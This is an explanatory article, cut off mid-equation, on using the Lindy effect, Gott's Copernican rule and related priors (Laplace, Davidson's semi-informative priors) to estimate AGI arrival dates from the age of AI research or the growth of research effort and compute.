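# Lindy and Copernican estimates of when AGI will arrive

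## How the two rules turn an age into a forecast

The Lindy effect and the Copernican "delta-t" argument are rules for estimating how much longer something will last from how long it has already lasted. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have more life ahead of them the older they get. The delta-t argument, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993, gives a similar result by assuming that you are looking at the thing at an ordinary moment in its lifetime.

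Forecasters have applied both rules to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Researchers have pursued AGI for about seventy years without reaching it, and the rules turn that age into a range of possible arrival dates. The range varies with the definition of AGI, and it changes a great deal depending on whether forecasters count years, research effort or the trend of progress. Some critics deny that age has any predictive value.

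### From a delicatessen to a statistical law

Lindy's was a New York delicatessen where show-business regulars discussed recent careers. In *Lindy's Law*, an article for The New Republic, Albert Goldman (1964) reported their "law" that a television comedian's life expectancy is proportional to his total exposure. His illustration implies the opposite. A comedian who took on a weekly show would probably not outlast the first season, while one who kept to specials and guest appearances might work into old age. On this account, a comedian has a limited stock of material, and exposure uses it up.

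The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot reused the name in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982) for a rule about growth. He wrote that a person will, on average, produce as much work in the future as they have so far. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), Toby Ord doubts that Goldman and Mandelbrot were describing the same principle. Goldman's text supports this doubt, since heavy past exposure shortens a career in his version but predicts a longer one in Mandelbrot's.

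Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the idea in *Antifragile* (2012). In his example, a book that has been in print for forty years can expect another forty, and if it lasts ten more years, it can then expect another fifty. Taleb also says that each year survived "doubles" the remaining life expectancy, but in his example ten more years in print add only ten years to it. He applies the effect only to "non-perishable" things, those with no natural limit on their lifespan, and takes it as a sign that they grow more robust with time.

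The name "Lindy" covers several claims. In the broad sense, which is Taleb's official one, expected remaining life only has to grow with age. In the narrow sense, remaining life equals age. Authors who use the narrow sense differ over whether "remaining life" means the average or the median, which is the length of time a thing has an even chance of surviving.

### Gott's delta-t argument

In astronomy, the Copernican principle is the assumption that we do not occupy a special place in the universe. In *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects*, Gott (1993) extended it to time by assuming that, unless we have reason to think otherwise, we are not observing something at a special moment in its life.

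The rest is short algebra. Let the thing's total life be T and its present age A, so that the fraction of its life already past is u = A/T. If the moment is an ordinary one, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance that u is no greater than some number x is simply x. The life still to come is T − A, which as a multiple of the present age is (1 − u)/u. For that multiple to be Y or more, u must be no greater than 1/(1+Y). Hence

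P(future ≥ Y × age) = 1/(1+Y).

For example, when Y = 3, the future is at least three times as long as the past only if you arrive during the first quarter of the thing's life. If you arrive at a random time, the chance of that is one in four. Setting Y = 1 gives the median, since there is an even chance that the thing will last at least as long again as it already has.

Gott usually quoted a 95% interval. A random moment has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 95% of a lifetime, outside the first and last fortieths. At the end of the first fortieth, 39 fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times the past, and at the start of the last fortieth it is 1/39 of the past. For intervals of other sizes, Crooked Timber's critical blog post *Against the Copernicans* (2007) gives the chance that the future lies between a and b times the past as 1/(a+1) − 1/(b+1).

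| Multiple of present age (Y) | Chance of lasting at least that much longer | For something 8 years old |
|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | 97.5% | about 2½ months |
| 1/3 | 75% | 2⅔ years |
| 1 | 50% | 8 years |
| 3 | 25% | 24 years |
| 9 | 10% | 72 years |
| 39 | 2.5% | 312 years |

The eight-year-old object in the last column is the Berlin Wall, which Gott visited on a summer holiday in 1969. Gott (1997) writes in *A grim reckoning* that he knew little about East-West relations and that his visit came at no particular point in the Wall's history. He therefore reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing the Wall in the middle two quarters of its life, and told a friend it had a 50% chance of standing for between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down in November 1989, twenty years later.

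The lower figure is 2⅔ years, a third of eight, but retellings vary. Ord gives it as 2.66 years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Carlton Caves, 2000) quotes a 1999 New Yorker interview with Gott, with the words "two and" in brackets before "two-thirds of a year", which suggests that the magazine had left out the two years.

The Wall is only weak evidence for the rule. A 50% interval should miss half the time, and the Wall stood for another two and a half times its 1969 age, close to the upper limit of three. The 95% interval misses less often because it is much wider, with an upper limit 1,521 times its lower limit. Gott's 95% interval for the future of *Homo sapiens*, at 200,000 years old, ran from 5,100 years to 7.8 million years.

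Gott did not think the rule fitted every occasion. Wedding guests should not use it to predict how long the marriage will last, he wrote, because they are there specifically to witness its beginning. Where records exist of how long similar things have lasted, he expected them to give better predictions, as life tables do for a person's lifespan. He thought the formula most useful for things like the human species, of which we know only one. Caves, a physicist, disputes even this, arguing that nobody can get from an age to a probability for T without some prior view of how long such things last.

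### Hazard, survival and the shape of a lifetime

Gott's rule and the Lindy effect describe the same curve, which can be shown with two functions from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that something lasts beyond age t. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it ends now, given that it has lasted until now. If a thousand books are still in print at age ten and fifty of them go out of print over the following year, the hazard at that age is about 5% a year. Each function determines the other, because the hazard at any age is the proportional rate at which S(t) falls at that age.

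If the hazard is a constant k, survival falls exponentially, S(t) = e^(−kt), and a thing's age does not help predict how much longer it will last. Caves gives the example of an atom in an excited state with an average life of 20 minutes. Its chance of lasting another 20 minutes is about 37%, whether it entered that state a moment ago or an hour ago. Radioactive decay works the same way, so a sample of a known isotope shows no Lindy effect.

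Human lifetimes show the opposite of the Lindy effect. After infancy, the mean and median time a person has left both fall with age. *Emergent lifetime distribution from complex network systems aging* (2023) notes that human lifetimes follow Gompertz's law, under which the death rate rises exponentially with age.

The Lindy effect in its broad sense appears when the hazard falls with age. Under Gott's rule, the chance of reaching (1+Y) times the present age is 1/(1+Y). Something that has reached age t₀ therefore has a chance t₀/t of reaching any later age t, and its hazard at age t is 1/t. A ten-year-old thing has a risk of ending of about 10% a year, and a hundred-year-old thing about 1% a year. Lifetimes then follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of lasting beyond t is proportional to 1/t.

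It is tempting to conclude, with Taleb, that old things must be getting tougher. Ord shows that they need not be. Take something whose hazard is constant but unknown, and suppose that every value from zero up to some maximum K is equally likely. Averaging all the exponential curves e^(−kt) over that range gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which for large t is very nearly 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with exponent 1. Nothing about the object has changed. The observer has learned something, because a thing with a high hazard would probably have ended by now, and each further year of survival shifts belief towards the low hazards. The same holds for a mixed population, as the fragile members drop out and leave the sturdy ones. Ord's example is radioactivity: isotopes in general show the Lindy effect, while no single isotope does.

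The result holds only if the hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero. If you are certain that it exceeds some floor, however small, the survival curve eventually becomes exponential and the Lindy effect fades.

### Why the mean and the median cannot both equal the age

Under Mandelbrot's version of the rule, work continues "on the average" for an equal additional amount, whereas under Gott's rule the median remaining time equals the age. Drawing on a result by the physicist Iddo Eliazar (2017), Ord shows in *Lindy's Law* that no single distribution can satisfy both.

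Start with the average. The average remaining life at age t equals the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by S(t). Require this to equal p times t at every age, differentiate, and the hazard comes out as (1 + 1/p)/t. Survival therefore falls as a power of t with exponent 1 + 1/p. In Mandelbrot's case p is 1 and the exponent is 2, so the chance of lasting to twice the present age is (1/2)², or one in four. (*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which derives the same law for the signals of alien technology, quotes the exponent of the probability density, and that is always one higher.)

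If the median remaining lifetime equals the present age, the chance of lasting to twice that age is one in two at every age, which gives a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. The other rule gives a one-in-four chance, so the two rules cannot both hold for the same thing.

If the exponent is 2, Taleb's forty-year-old book has an average remaining life of forty years, but it has an even chance of going out of print within about seventeen, because a few very long-lived titles pull the average up. If the exponent is 1, as in Gott's rule, the book has an even chance of going out of print within forty years, and its average remaining life is infinite. Each doubling of the age is half as likely to be reached but spans twice as many years, so every doubling adds the same amount to the average, without limit. A forecaster using Gott's rule can therefore give a median and an interval for when something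 will end, but not an expected date.

Ord leans towards the median form because both Gott's argument and the case of the unknown constant hazard lead to it. He also warns that the far end of such a curve covers durations longer than any yet observed, and that a new phenomenon could cut it off.

### From a thing that lasts to a goal nobody has met

The question about a book or a wall is when it will stop existing. The period in which a goal remains unmet can be treated as lasting in the same way. That period's age is counted from some chosen start, and it ends on the day someone meets the goal.

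In 1996 James Glanz asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would next win it (Glanz 2000, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*). The drought was 79 years old. Dividing 79 by 39 gives about two years and multiplying it by 39 gives 3,081, so Gott put the chance at 95% that the team would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if it still existed then. The team won in 2005 (Gott 2007, *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*).

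He applied the same method to the stock market. In October 1999 the Dow Jones index had gone 723 days without a record one-day fall, and he told a reporter he was 95% confident that the wait would end between 7 November 1999 and 31 December 2076. A record fall came on 14 April 2000.

Both forecasts came with the caveat that the team might cease to exist or people might stop recording the Dow. The wait for any goal can likewise end because someone meets it or because nobody is left pursuing it, and the rule alone doesn't give separate probabilities for the two. In the sporting and financial examples, the wait clearly starts at the last title or the last record fall. A goal that nobody has ever met has no such starting point, so the forecaster must choose one, and every figure in the forecast scales with the length of the wait that results.

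For AGI, S(t) is the probability that AGI has not arrived t years after the chosen start, and the hazard rate is the chance per year that it arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. Under Gott's rule, that chance shrinks as the wait grows. Each year that passes without AGI also moves the median arrival date two years later, because the forecast starts a year later and the median remaining wait, which equals the time already elapsed, is a year longer.

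## The view that seventy years without AGI point to about seventy more

The most direct way to apply Gott's rule to AGI is to count calendar years. If today is a random point in the wait that began in the 1950s, that wait has an even chance of lasting at least another seventy years. People mostly make this argument informally, in forum posts and comments, and several treat the answer as a first guess and then adjust it.

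### Turchin's estimate

Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, made such an estimate in *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that Gott's formula suits strong AI, his term for AGI, because creating it is so unusual a task that nobody has a usable prior for it. He dated AI research from 1950, which made it 65 years old, and concluded that AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2080 and a 95% chance of arriving within 1,300 years.

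The 1,300 is slightly too high because 20 times the present age is the whole wait, including the 65 years already gone. The rule gives a 95% chance of arrival within a further 19 times the present age, or 1,235 years. The error makes little difference to a forecast this wide. Turchin called the forecast vague and remarked that few people would deny that AI will almost certainly arrive within a thousand years.

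One commenter doubted that the method works for things that do not exist yet, and asked whether we should expect, with 75% confidence, that someone will have solved the problems of the EmDrive, a proposed thruster that would need no propellant, by 2057. Turchin answered that the method should work wherever people are clearly trying to create something physically possible. His forecast therefore assumes that AGI is possible, as he stated. Another commenter pointed out that people might lose interest or run out of resources first, so the chance of AGI itself by 2080 is somewhat below 50%.

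In the same post, Turchin preferred an estimate based on the growth of research, which gave a date decades earlier than 2080. In a later paper, *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, he counted 67 years from 1951 to 2018 and got a median of 2085. He found this "surprisingly close" to the 2062 he took from a survey of experts, though the two dates are 23 years apart. He described the whole exercise as "just speculation" and again shortened the wait to allow for the growing number of researchers.

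### The sum from 1956 to 2026

Many people who use the rule count from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth College summer workshop on artificial intelligence. Its organizers based their proposal on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also dates the field from the workshop and describes AGI as one of the field's central aims since then.

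At the end of 2026 the wait is about 70 years old. Under Gott's rule, the chance that it lasts at least Z more years is 70/(70+Z), so the chance that it ends within Z years is

P(AGI within Z years) = Z/(70+Z).

The formula gives a 1/71 chance, or 1.4%, that AGI arrives within one year. The chance reaches 25% after a little over 23 years and 50% after 70 years, which puts the median date at 2096.

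| By the end of | Years from the end of 2026 | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 2031 | 5 | 6.7% |
| 2036 | 10 | 12.5% |
| about 2050 | 23 | 25% |
| 2096 | 70 | 50% |
| 2236 | 210 | 75% |

Gott's 95% interval for the remaining wait runs from just under two years (70/39) to 2,730 years (39 × 70). "AGI in 2096" is therefore a poor summary of the forecast. Half of the probability lies between about 2050 and 2236, and a quarter lies after that.

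Spreading the 50% chance of AGI by the median date evenly over the years until then understates the near-term chance by about half. In 2018, when the wait had lasted 62 years, an even spread over the next 62 years gave about 0.8% a year. The rule itself gave 1/63, or 1.6%, for the first of those years. That yearly chance shrinks as the wait grows, and it would reach 0.8% only in 2080.

Laplace's rule of succession gives almost the same result. Under this rule, the chance of success at the next attempt, after n failures and no successes, is 1/(n+2). If each year counts as one attempt, seventy years without AGI give a 1/72 chance of AGI in the next year, which also rounds to 1.4%.

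Both calculations appear in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), a LessWrong discussion in which contributors posted probabilities for when human-level AGI would arrive. One contributor counted 64 years from Dartmouth and got 21.3, 64 and 192 more years for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. This contributor put roughly a 10% chance on AGI taking 500 years or more, and noted that the rule gave nearly the same figure (64/564, or 11%). The final forecast blended these figures with a much earlier range, 2028 to 2045, for the case in which the machine learning methods of 2020 were enough. Another contributor began with a colleague's forecast that applied Laplace's rule from Dartmouth, calling it the most straightforward historical base rate to use, and then moved some probability from the next five years to later dates.

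That adjustment concerns the yearly chance of AGI, which falls from the start under the rule. Users of the rule tend to overlook that this always makes the next year the most likely one for AGI to arrive. Someone in the thread objected that this puts too much probability on the coming months and years, when people can see that AGI is not about to arrive.

Some sceptics think AGI is much less likely to arrive soon than the calendar rule implies. *Thoughts on short timelines*, an essay on s-risks.org, questions whether ignorance could justify even a 10% chance of AGI within ten years. On those grounds, one would also have to give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the financial system, and would end up almost certain that something extraordinary was about to happen. The calendar rule gives AGI 12.5%, and it gives the same figure to every goal that people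 have pursued unsuccessfully for seventy years. It does not give that figure to everything nobody understands, because the chance depends on how long each thing has gone without happening. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, saw "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years, where the rule would have given about 9%. Bouchard relied on technical arguments and expert opinion, not the age of the field. Ruling out AGI in the near future takes arguments of that kind, because Gott's rule leaves it a real possibility.

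### A median that recedes

The median's retreat of two years for every year of waiting can be written as

median date = 2 × present year − start year.

For 2026 and a 1956 start, this gives 4052 − 1956 = 2096. In 2027 it will give 2098 if AGI has not arrived by then. Turchin, writing in 2015 and starting from 1950, got 2080. The same starting year gives 2102 in 2026, so his estimate has moved 22 years later in eleven years.

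The original forecast already contains the later ones, so a forecaster who moves the median later is not changing the answer to avoid being wrong. If 2096 comes without AGI, the wait will be 140 years old and the new median will be 2236, which the table already gives as the date by which the chance reaches 75%. Half of the probability that remained after 2096 lay before 2236 and half after it, so the forecaster of 2096 has only ruled out the years that have passed.

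The receding date makes the forecast hard to refute. If AGI arrives in the next few years, that will count somewhat against the rule, which gave it a low probability. But if AGI doesn't arrive, no delay will ever clearly refute the rule, because the forecast lengthens with the wait. Testing the rule would require applying it to many waits of different kinds and counting how often they ended within the predicted interval.

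The median date under Gott's rule also moves back faster than the dates forecasters give. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, an analysis of 95 past predictions, tested the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away and found some evidence for it. A date that stays 20 years away moves back one year per year, while the rule's median moves back two. Both were about 20 years away in the 1970s, when the field was about 20 years old, and the gap between them has grown since.

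### Why anyone would forecast this way

A forecaster who uses this rule needs only two dates. Most other forecasts of AGI depend on an estimate of how much computing power a human-level system would need, how many discoveries are missing, or how far present methods will go. Each of these estimates can be wrong by a large factor, and AI experts disagree about all of them. Because the rule doesn't depend on them, it at least gives a definite distribution, with a long tail, to someone who has no view on the technical questions or distrusts every existing view.

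It is also hard to get carried away while using the doubling rule, because neither an impressive demonstration nor a disappointing one changes the year of the Dartmouth workshop, from which the rule counts. The contributor to the 2020 thread who began with this rule explained that they gave more weight to such outside considerations than to detailed knowledge of the field. Their starting median, 2084, was 37 years later than the median of the thread's combined forecast, which weighted contributions by readers' votes. This insensitivity is useful when excitement is a poor guide, but it also hides the fact that a field is close to its goal when it really is. The calculation gives no way to tell which situation applies.

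The essayist Freddie deBoer has made a related argument against excitement about AI, though he gives no date for AGI. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer (2024) supposed that humanity will last at least 300,000 years and that a person lives for 100. Because one life covers so small a share of that time, he argued, we should start out extremely sceptical of any claim that our own lifetime contains an era of transformation by AI. He put the share at 0.33%, but it is a tenth of that, as Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* noted. deBoer also argued, and repeated in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, that people believe such claims because we each experience the world from its centre and so readily assume that our own time is special.

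deBoer's essay shares an assumption with Gott's rule, but he measures against the whole of human existence, while Turchin measures against the age of AI research. This changes the result enormously. Counting the wait from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, which deBoer puts at about 250,000 years ago, Gott's rule gives AGI about a 0.04% chance of arriving in the next century. Counting from Dartmouth, it gives 59%. Nobody was trying to build AGI for nearly all of those 250,000 years, and failure to achieve something that nobody attempts tells us little about how hard it is. For this question the shorter count is easier to defend.

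One of deBoer's readers objected to the assumption itself, comparing it to quoting the average rate of plane crashes when a wing has just come off. The lost wing stood for the power to destroy civilization with nuclear weapons, which no earlier generation had. The reader also cited deBoer's statement that about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive today. If every human life is equally likely to fall in a special period, the reader wrote, the chance that ours does is about 7%, which is far from negligible.

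The pure calendar version of the argument is hard to find in more recent writing. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* used "Lindy's Law" to estimate the wait for the next research paradigm, and concluded that AGI could still arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Writers who expect a long wait, such as Bouchard, tend to argue from the limits of present systems. When they use history, they usually point out that earlier predictions of AGI were wrong. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists among its reasons for doubt that some of the well-known people now predicting AGI soon have made aggressive predictions that failed.

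### How far past over-optimism supports the rule

The field's reputation for over-optimism comes mainly from its first two decades. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many published predictions back to their sources and concluded that hype about AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some researchers did make confident predictions in those years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design its own successors would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

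Other famous examples are weaker than they look. In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online table of such forecasts, lists this under 1965 as a prediction for 1985. Muehlhauser quotes the rest of the passage, in which Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant AGI.

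In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". John McCarthy, another founder of AI, told a reporter in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years", which is about as cautious as Gott's rule.

These failures are also hard to use as support for the rule, because the field was so young that the rule would have given an earlier median than the insiders did. The table below compares some of the forecasts collected by Muehlhauser and *Timeline of AI timelines* with the median the rule would have given in the same year, counting from 1956.

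| Year | Forecast | Date forecast | Median under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Simon, any work a man can do | 1980 | 1964 |
| 1962 | Good, explosion of progress | 1978 | 1968 |
| 1970 | Good, "ultraintelligent machine" | about 1994 | 1984 |
| 1972 | Survey of 67 computer scientists, middle answer | 1992–2022 | 1988 |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec, roboticist | 2010 | 2020 |
| 2011 | Conference survey, Future of Humanity Institute | 2050 | 2066 |

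Gott's rule was more optimistic than the experts until at least 1972, and had become more pessimistic by 1988 as the failures accumulated. Its advantage in the early years was its wider range. Good wrote in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", a range that ended in 1989. In 1962, Gott's rule would have given a chance of about 9% that the wait would last until the end of 2026, which is low but allows for what happened.

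The record therefore supports wide intervals more strongly than it supports any particular median. It also gives some reason to discount expert predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* found that these were inconsistent with one another and could not be told apart from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. But discounting the experts does not lead to seventy years in particular. The forecaster still needs another starting point, and the calendar rule is one of several.

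Experts have not been consistently too optimistic about AI. In the 1972 survey, 42% of respondents expected adult human-level systems to take more than fifty years, and they were right. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. He also found that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. By his account, the field had one major period of over-optimism about general intelligence in its first half-century, which is weak evidence that today's forecasters are repeating the mistake.

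## The view that the rule should count effort, not years

Counting the wait in years gives 1960 the same weight as 2025, although hardly anyone worked on AI in 1960. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 101,000 attendees, some of them online, at sixteen large AI conferences in 2025. It also counts about 102,000 English-language AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, a pace at which the yearly number doubles about every eight years. If the growth is steady, the running total doubles at the same pace, so roughly half of all AI papers are less than about eight years old.

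If research output keeps doubling every eight years until AGI arrives, half of all the papers written by then will date from the last eight years before AGI, and three quarters from the last sixteen. If today's research is a typical sample of those papers, AGI is probably close in calendar time.

### Turchin's second estimate

In the same 2015 post that gave a median of 2080, Turchin redid the calculation using research effort instead of years and preferred the result. His figures showed that the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010. He concluded that research doubles every five to ten years, and chose five because of the recent boom in neural networks. At that rate, the next five years would produce at least as much research as all the years before them. He therefore gave AI a 50% chance of arriving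 by 2020 and a 95% chance within 15 to 20 years, and concluded that it would almost certainly exist before 2035.

Turchin's stated assumptions were that AI is possible, that research will keep growing exponentially, and that he had applied the Copernican principle correctly. He also noted that his dates agreed with those of well-known futurists, such as Ray Kurzweil's 2029. That agreement adds little evidence, since several of the forecasts he listed were also extrapolations of accelerating trends.

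### Why the Lindy effect disappears

Gott's rule can apply to quantities other than time. Ord gives the example of picking a random house on a street and finding that its number is n. By Gott's reasoning, the street has an even chance of containing more than 2n houses. The same reasoning can apply to research effort. If researchers have spent R units of effort so far without reaching AGI, the chance that AGI takes more than some larger total R′ is R/R′.

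To turn this into dates, the forecaster needs to know how fast effort accumulates. Suppose the total doubles every d years. In t years it will be R × 2^(t/d), and the chance that AGI has still not arrived by then is

S(t) = R / (R × 2^(t/d)) = 2^(−t/d),

with t counted from today. The median wait is therefore d, one doubling. A 95% chance of arrival requires twenty times the present total, which takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, doublings.

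With Turchin's five-year doubling time, 4.3 doublings take 21.6 years, which puts the 95% date at about 2037. His 15 years are three doublings, which give 87.5%, and his 20 years are four, which give 94%, so the 95% figure was rounded up slightly.

The hazard rate under this formula is constant, at 0.69/d. With a five-year doubling time, AGI has about a 13% chance of arriving in any given year, compared with 1.4% for the coming year under the calendar rule. Gott's rule still makes each further unit of effort less likely to succeed than the one before, in proportion to 1/R, but the field spends effort at a rate proportional to R, so the two effects cancel. The time already spent waiting for AGI therefore has no bearing on how many more years the wait will last. This agrees with Ord's more general result that the Lindy effect disappears when the hazard grows exponentially, even if its scale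 is unknown.

Unlike Gott's rule in years, the forecast also has a finite average wait, which is 1.44 times the doubling time, or a little over seven years in Turchin's case. Each year that passes without AGI makes the median date one year later, compared with two years later under the calendar rule.

### How the 2015 forecast stands now

Eleven years later, AGI has not arrived. With a five-year doubling time, the formula put the probability of that outcome at 2^(−11/5), or about 22%. The outcome counts slightly against the forecast but does not refute it.

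The 2035 date no longer holds, though. Applying the formula again at the end of 2026 gives a median at the end of 2031 and a 95% date in 2048. The chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is 71%, because a constant hazard does not depend on how long we have already waited. Turchin has since repeated the argument with a date of around 2030.

Growth has also slowed, which counts against him. Stanford HAI's publication counts grew by an average of 8.8% a year between 2013 and 2024, a doubling time of 8.2 years. In 2024 they grew by 6.3%, which would double them in a little over eleven years. With the 8.2-year doubling time, a forecast starting in 2015 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2024 and a 95% chance by 2051, with a 39% chance that the wait would last until at least the end of 2026. These counts are a rough guide to effort. They leave out work not published in indexed outlets, and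 Stanford HAI cautions that volume does not measure quality.

### Effort that grows more slowly

Exponential growth is a strong assumption. A weaker one, that a field adds the same number of researchers every year, gives an answer between the calendar rule's and Turchin's. Yearly effort then rises in a straight line, and total effort grows as the square of the field's age. Ord shows that if the hazard grows as t^β, with an unknown scale, the survival curve falls as 1/t^(β + 1). Here β is 1, so the chance that AGI takes more than t years from the start, given that it has already taken 70, is (70/t)². That chance falls to one half when t is 70 × √2, or about 99, so the median wait is about 29 years.

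If total effort rises as the cube of the field's age, the same steps put the median arrival at 70 × 2^(1/3), or 88, years from the field's start, which leaves a median wait of about 18 years. The Lindy effect persists under both the square and the cube, but it is weaker. The median remaining wait is 41% of the field's age under the square and 26% under the cube, compared with 100% when Gott's rule is applied to years.

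AI research has grown faster than either. Fitting a power of the field's age to the increase in papers between 2013 and 2024 gives an exponent of a little over six. The median wait is then 8.2 years, the same as with exponential growth, because a forecast over such a short period depends almost entirely on the current growth rate. The two forecasts differ over longer periods, with the 95% point 43 years away under the power law and 36 under the exponential.

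### Which effort?

A forecaster could count AI researchers instead of papers, which would measure effort more directly, but nobody has a reliable count of them over time. Tom Davidson collected several proxies in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, and they imply that the number of researchers grows by 3% to 21% a year. The low figure comes from a decade of publication data and the high one from attendance at the largest conferences between 2011 and 2018. He preferred 11.4%, the average growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years. His range alone puts the median wait anywhere from under four years to more than 23.

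Spending and computing power grow much faster. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. The table applies the doubling formula to these rates and compares the results with the calendar rule.

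| What the forecaster counts | Growth per year | Median wait from the end of 2026 | 95% chance of AGI within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since 1956 | none | 70 years | 1,330 years |
| AI papers | 8.8% | 8 years | 36 years |
| AI researchers (Davidson's preferred proxy) | 11.4% | 6 years | 28 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 3.3 years |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5-fold | 7 months | 2.4 years |
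| Training compute | fivefold | 5 months | 1.9 years |

The last row gives AGI an even chance of arriving by June 2027, based only on the growth of computing. Few people would accept that, and the recent past is enough to reject it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. A forecaster who applied Gott's rule to compute in that year would have put the chance that AGI would still not have arrived by now at about one in 10,000. Applied at the end of 2020, the rule would have put that chance at about 60% counting papers and 91% counting years.

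This test punishes only forecasts that come too early. A forecaster who expected AGI in the year 5000 would get a perfect score. Still, the test does show that the rule can fail badly when applied to a quantity that grows very fast.

### Counting doublings instead of units

The exponential formula gives each doubling of effort a 50% chance of producing AGI, however many doublings have already failed. Davidson estimates, assuming ten researchers in 1956, that the number of researchers had doubled about eleven times by 2019. If the formula were right, the chance of eleven failures in a row would be about 1 in 2,000, which would normally be a reason to doubt the 50% figure.

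Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, rejected the single researcher-year as a unit. With that unit, a forecaster would be just as confident that AGI will arrive next year after a thousand years of failure, as long as effort kept growing exponentially, and he thought this unreasonable. It would also concentrate the probability of AGI in a narrow range of years, which is hard to justify when we don't know how hard AGI is.

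The thousand-year case is far-fetched, since no field could double every few years for that long. But the coin tosses show that the objection is still serious on a smaller scale.

Davidson's preferred unit is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. Each increase has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and the forecaster lowers the estimate of that chance with every failure. If the field grows at a steady rate, it produces the same number of 1% increases every year, so the unit works much like a calendar year and the Lindy effect applies again.

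The change of unit matters a great deal for compute. Davidson assumed that the largest training run of 1956 used as much computing as one dollar could buy, and estimated that the price of computing then fell by a factor of about 10¹¹ by 2020, when the language model GPT-3 cost some $4.6 million to train. That makes about 59 doublings of training compute by 2020, and Epoch AI's figure adds another 13. If each doubling counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next doubling a chance of about 1.4% of bringing AGI and puts the median another 72 or so doublings away, which would take 31 years at the present pace. The same record gives a median of five months if the forecaster counts operations instead of doublings. Even the 31-year estimate is too short, because 72 more doublings would multiply training compute by more than 10²¹, and the pace would have to slow long before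 that.

Because Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, Davidson modified it to start from a chance of 1 in 300 for the first calendar year of research, a figure he chose by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies. After 64 years without AGI, the annual chance falls to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 comes to about 4%. Counting each 1% increase in researcher-years as an attempt raises this to 8%, because AI research was growing at about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had averaged 4.3%. Counting each 1% increase in the largest training run raises it to 15%. Counting effort still makes an earlier date more likely, but it multiplies the probability by two to four, whereas Turchin's method brought the date forward by decades.

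The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts this framework's central estimates between the 2030s and mid-century, depending on the unit and the growth of inputs. Davidson's own estimates are much later. His central estimate gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100 and his high-end estimate gave it 35%, so neither has a median this century.

Events since 2021 give reasons both to lower and to raise his estimate. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central figure for 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%. His cautious forecast was that training compute would grow by a factor of about 2,000 between 2020 and 2036, but Epoch AI estimates that it has already grown by more than that. Each extra doubling counts as another failed attempt, which lowers the estimated chance per attempt. But if the growth continues, there will be more attempts before 2036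 than he allowed for.

### If later discoveries are harder

Gott's rule, applied to raw effort, counts a researcher-year in 2026 the same as one in 1960. A commenter on Turchin's post argued that a few people made the field's early breakthroughs quickly because many easy discoveries remained. Turchin granted that complex projects tend to need more time and money than expected, and that AI in particular has proved harder than its researchers thought.

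A model that Davidson borrows from the economist Charles Jones makes the objection precise. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Then progress per year is

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ,

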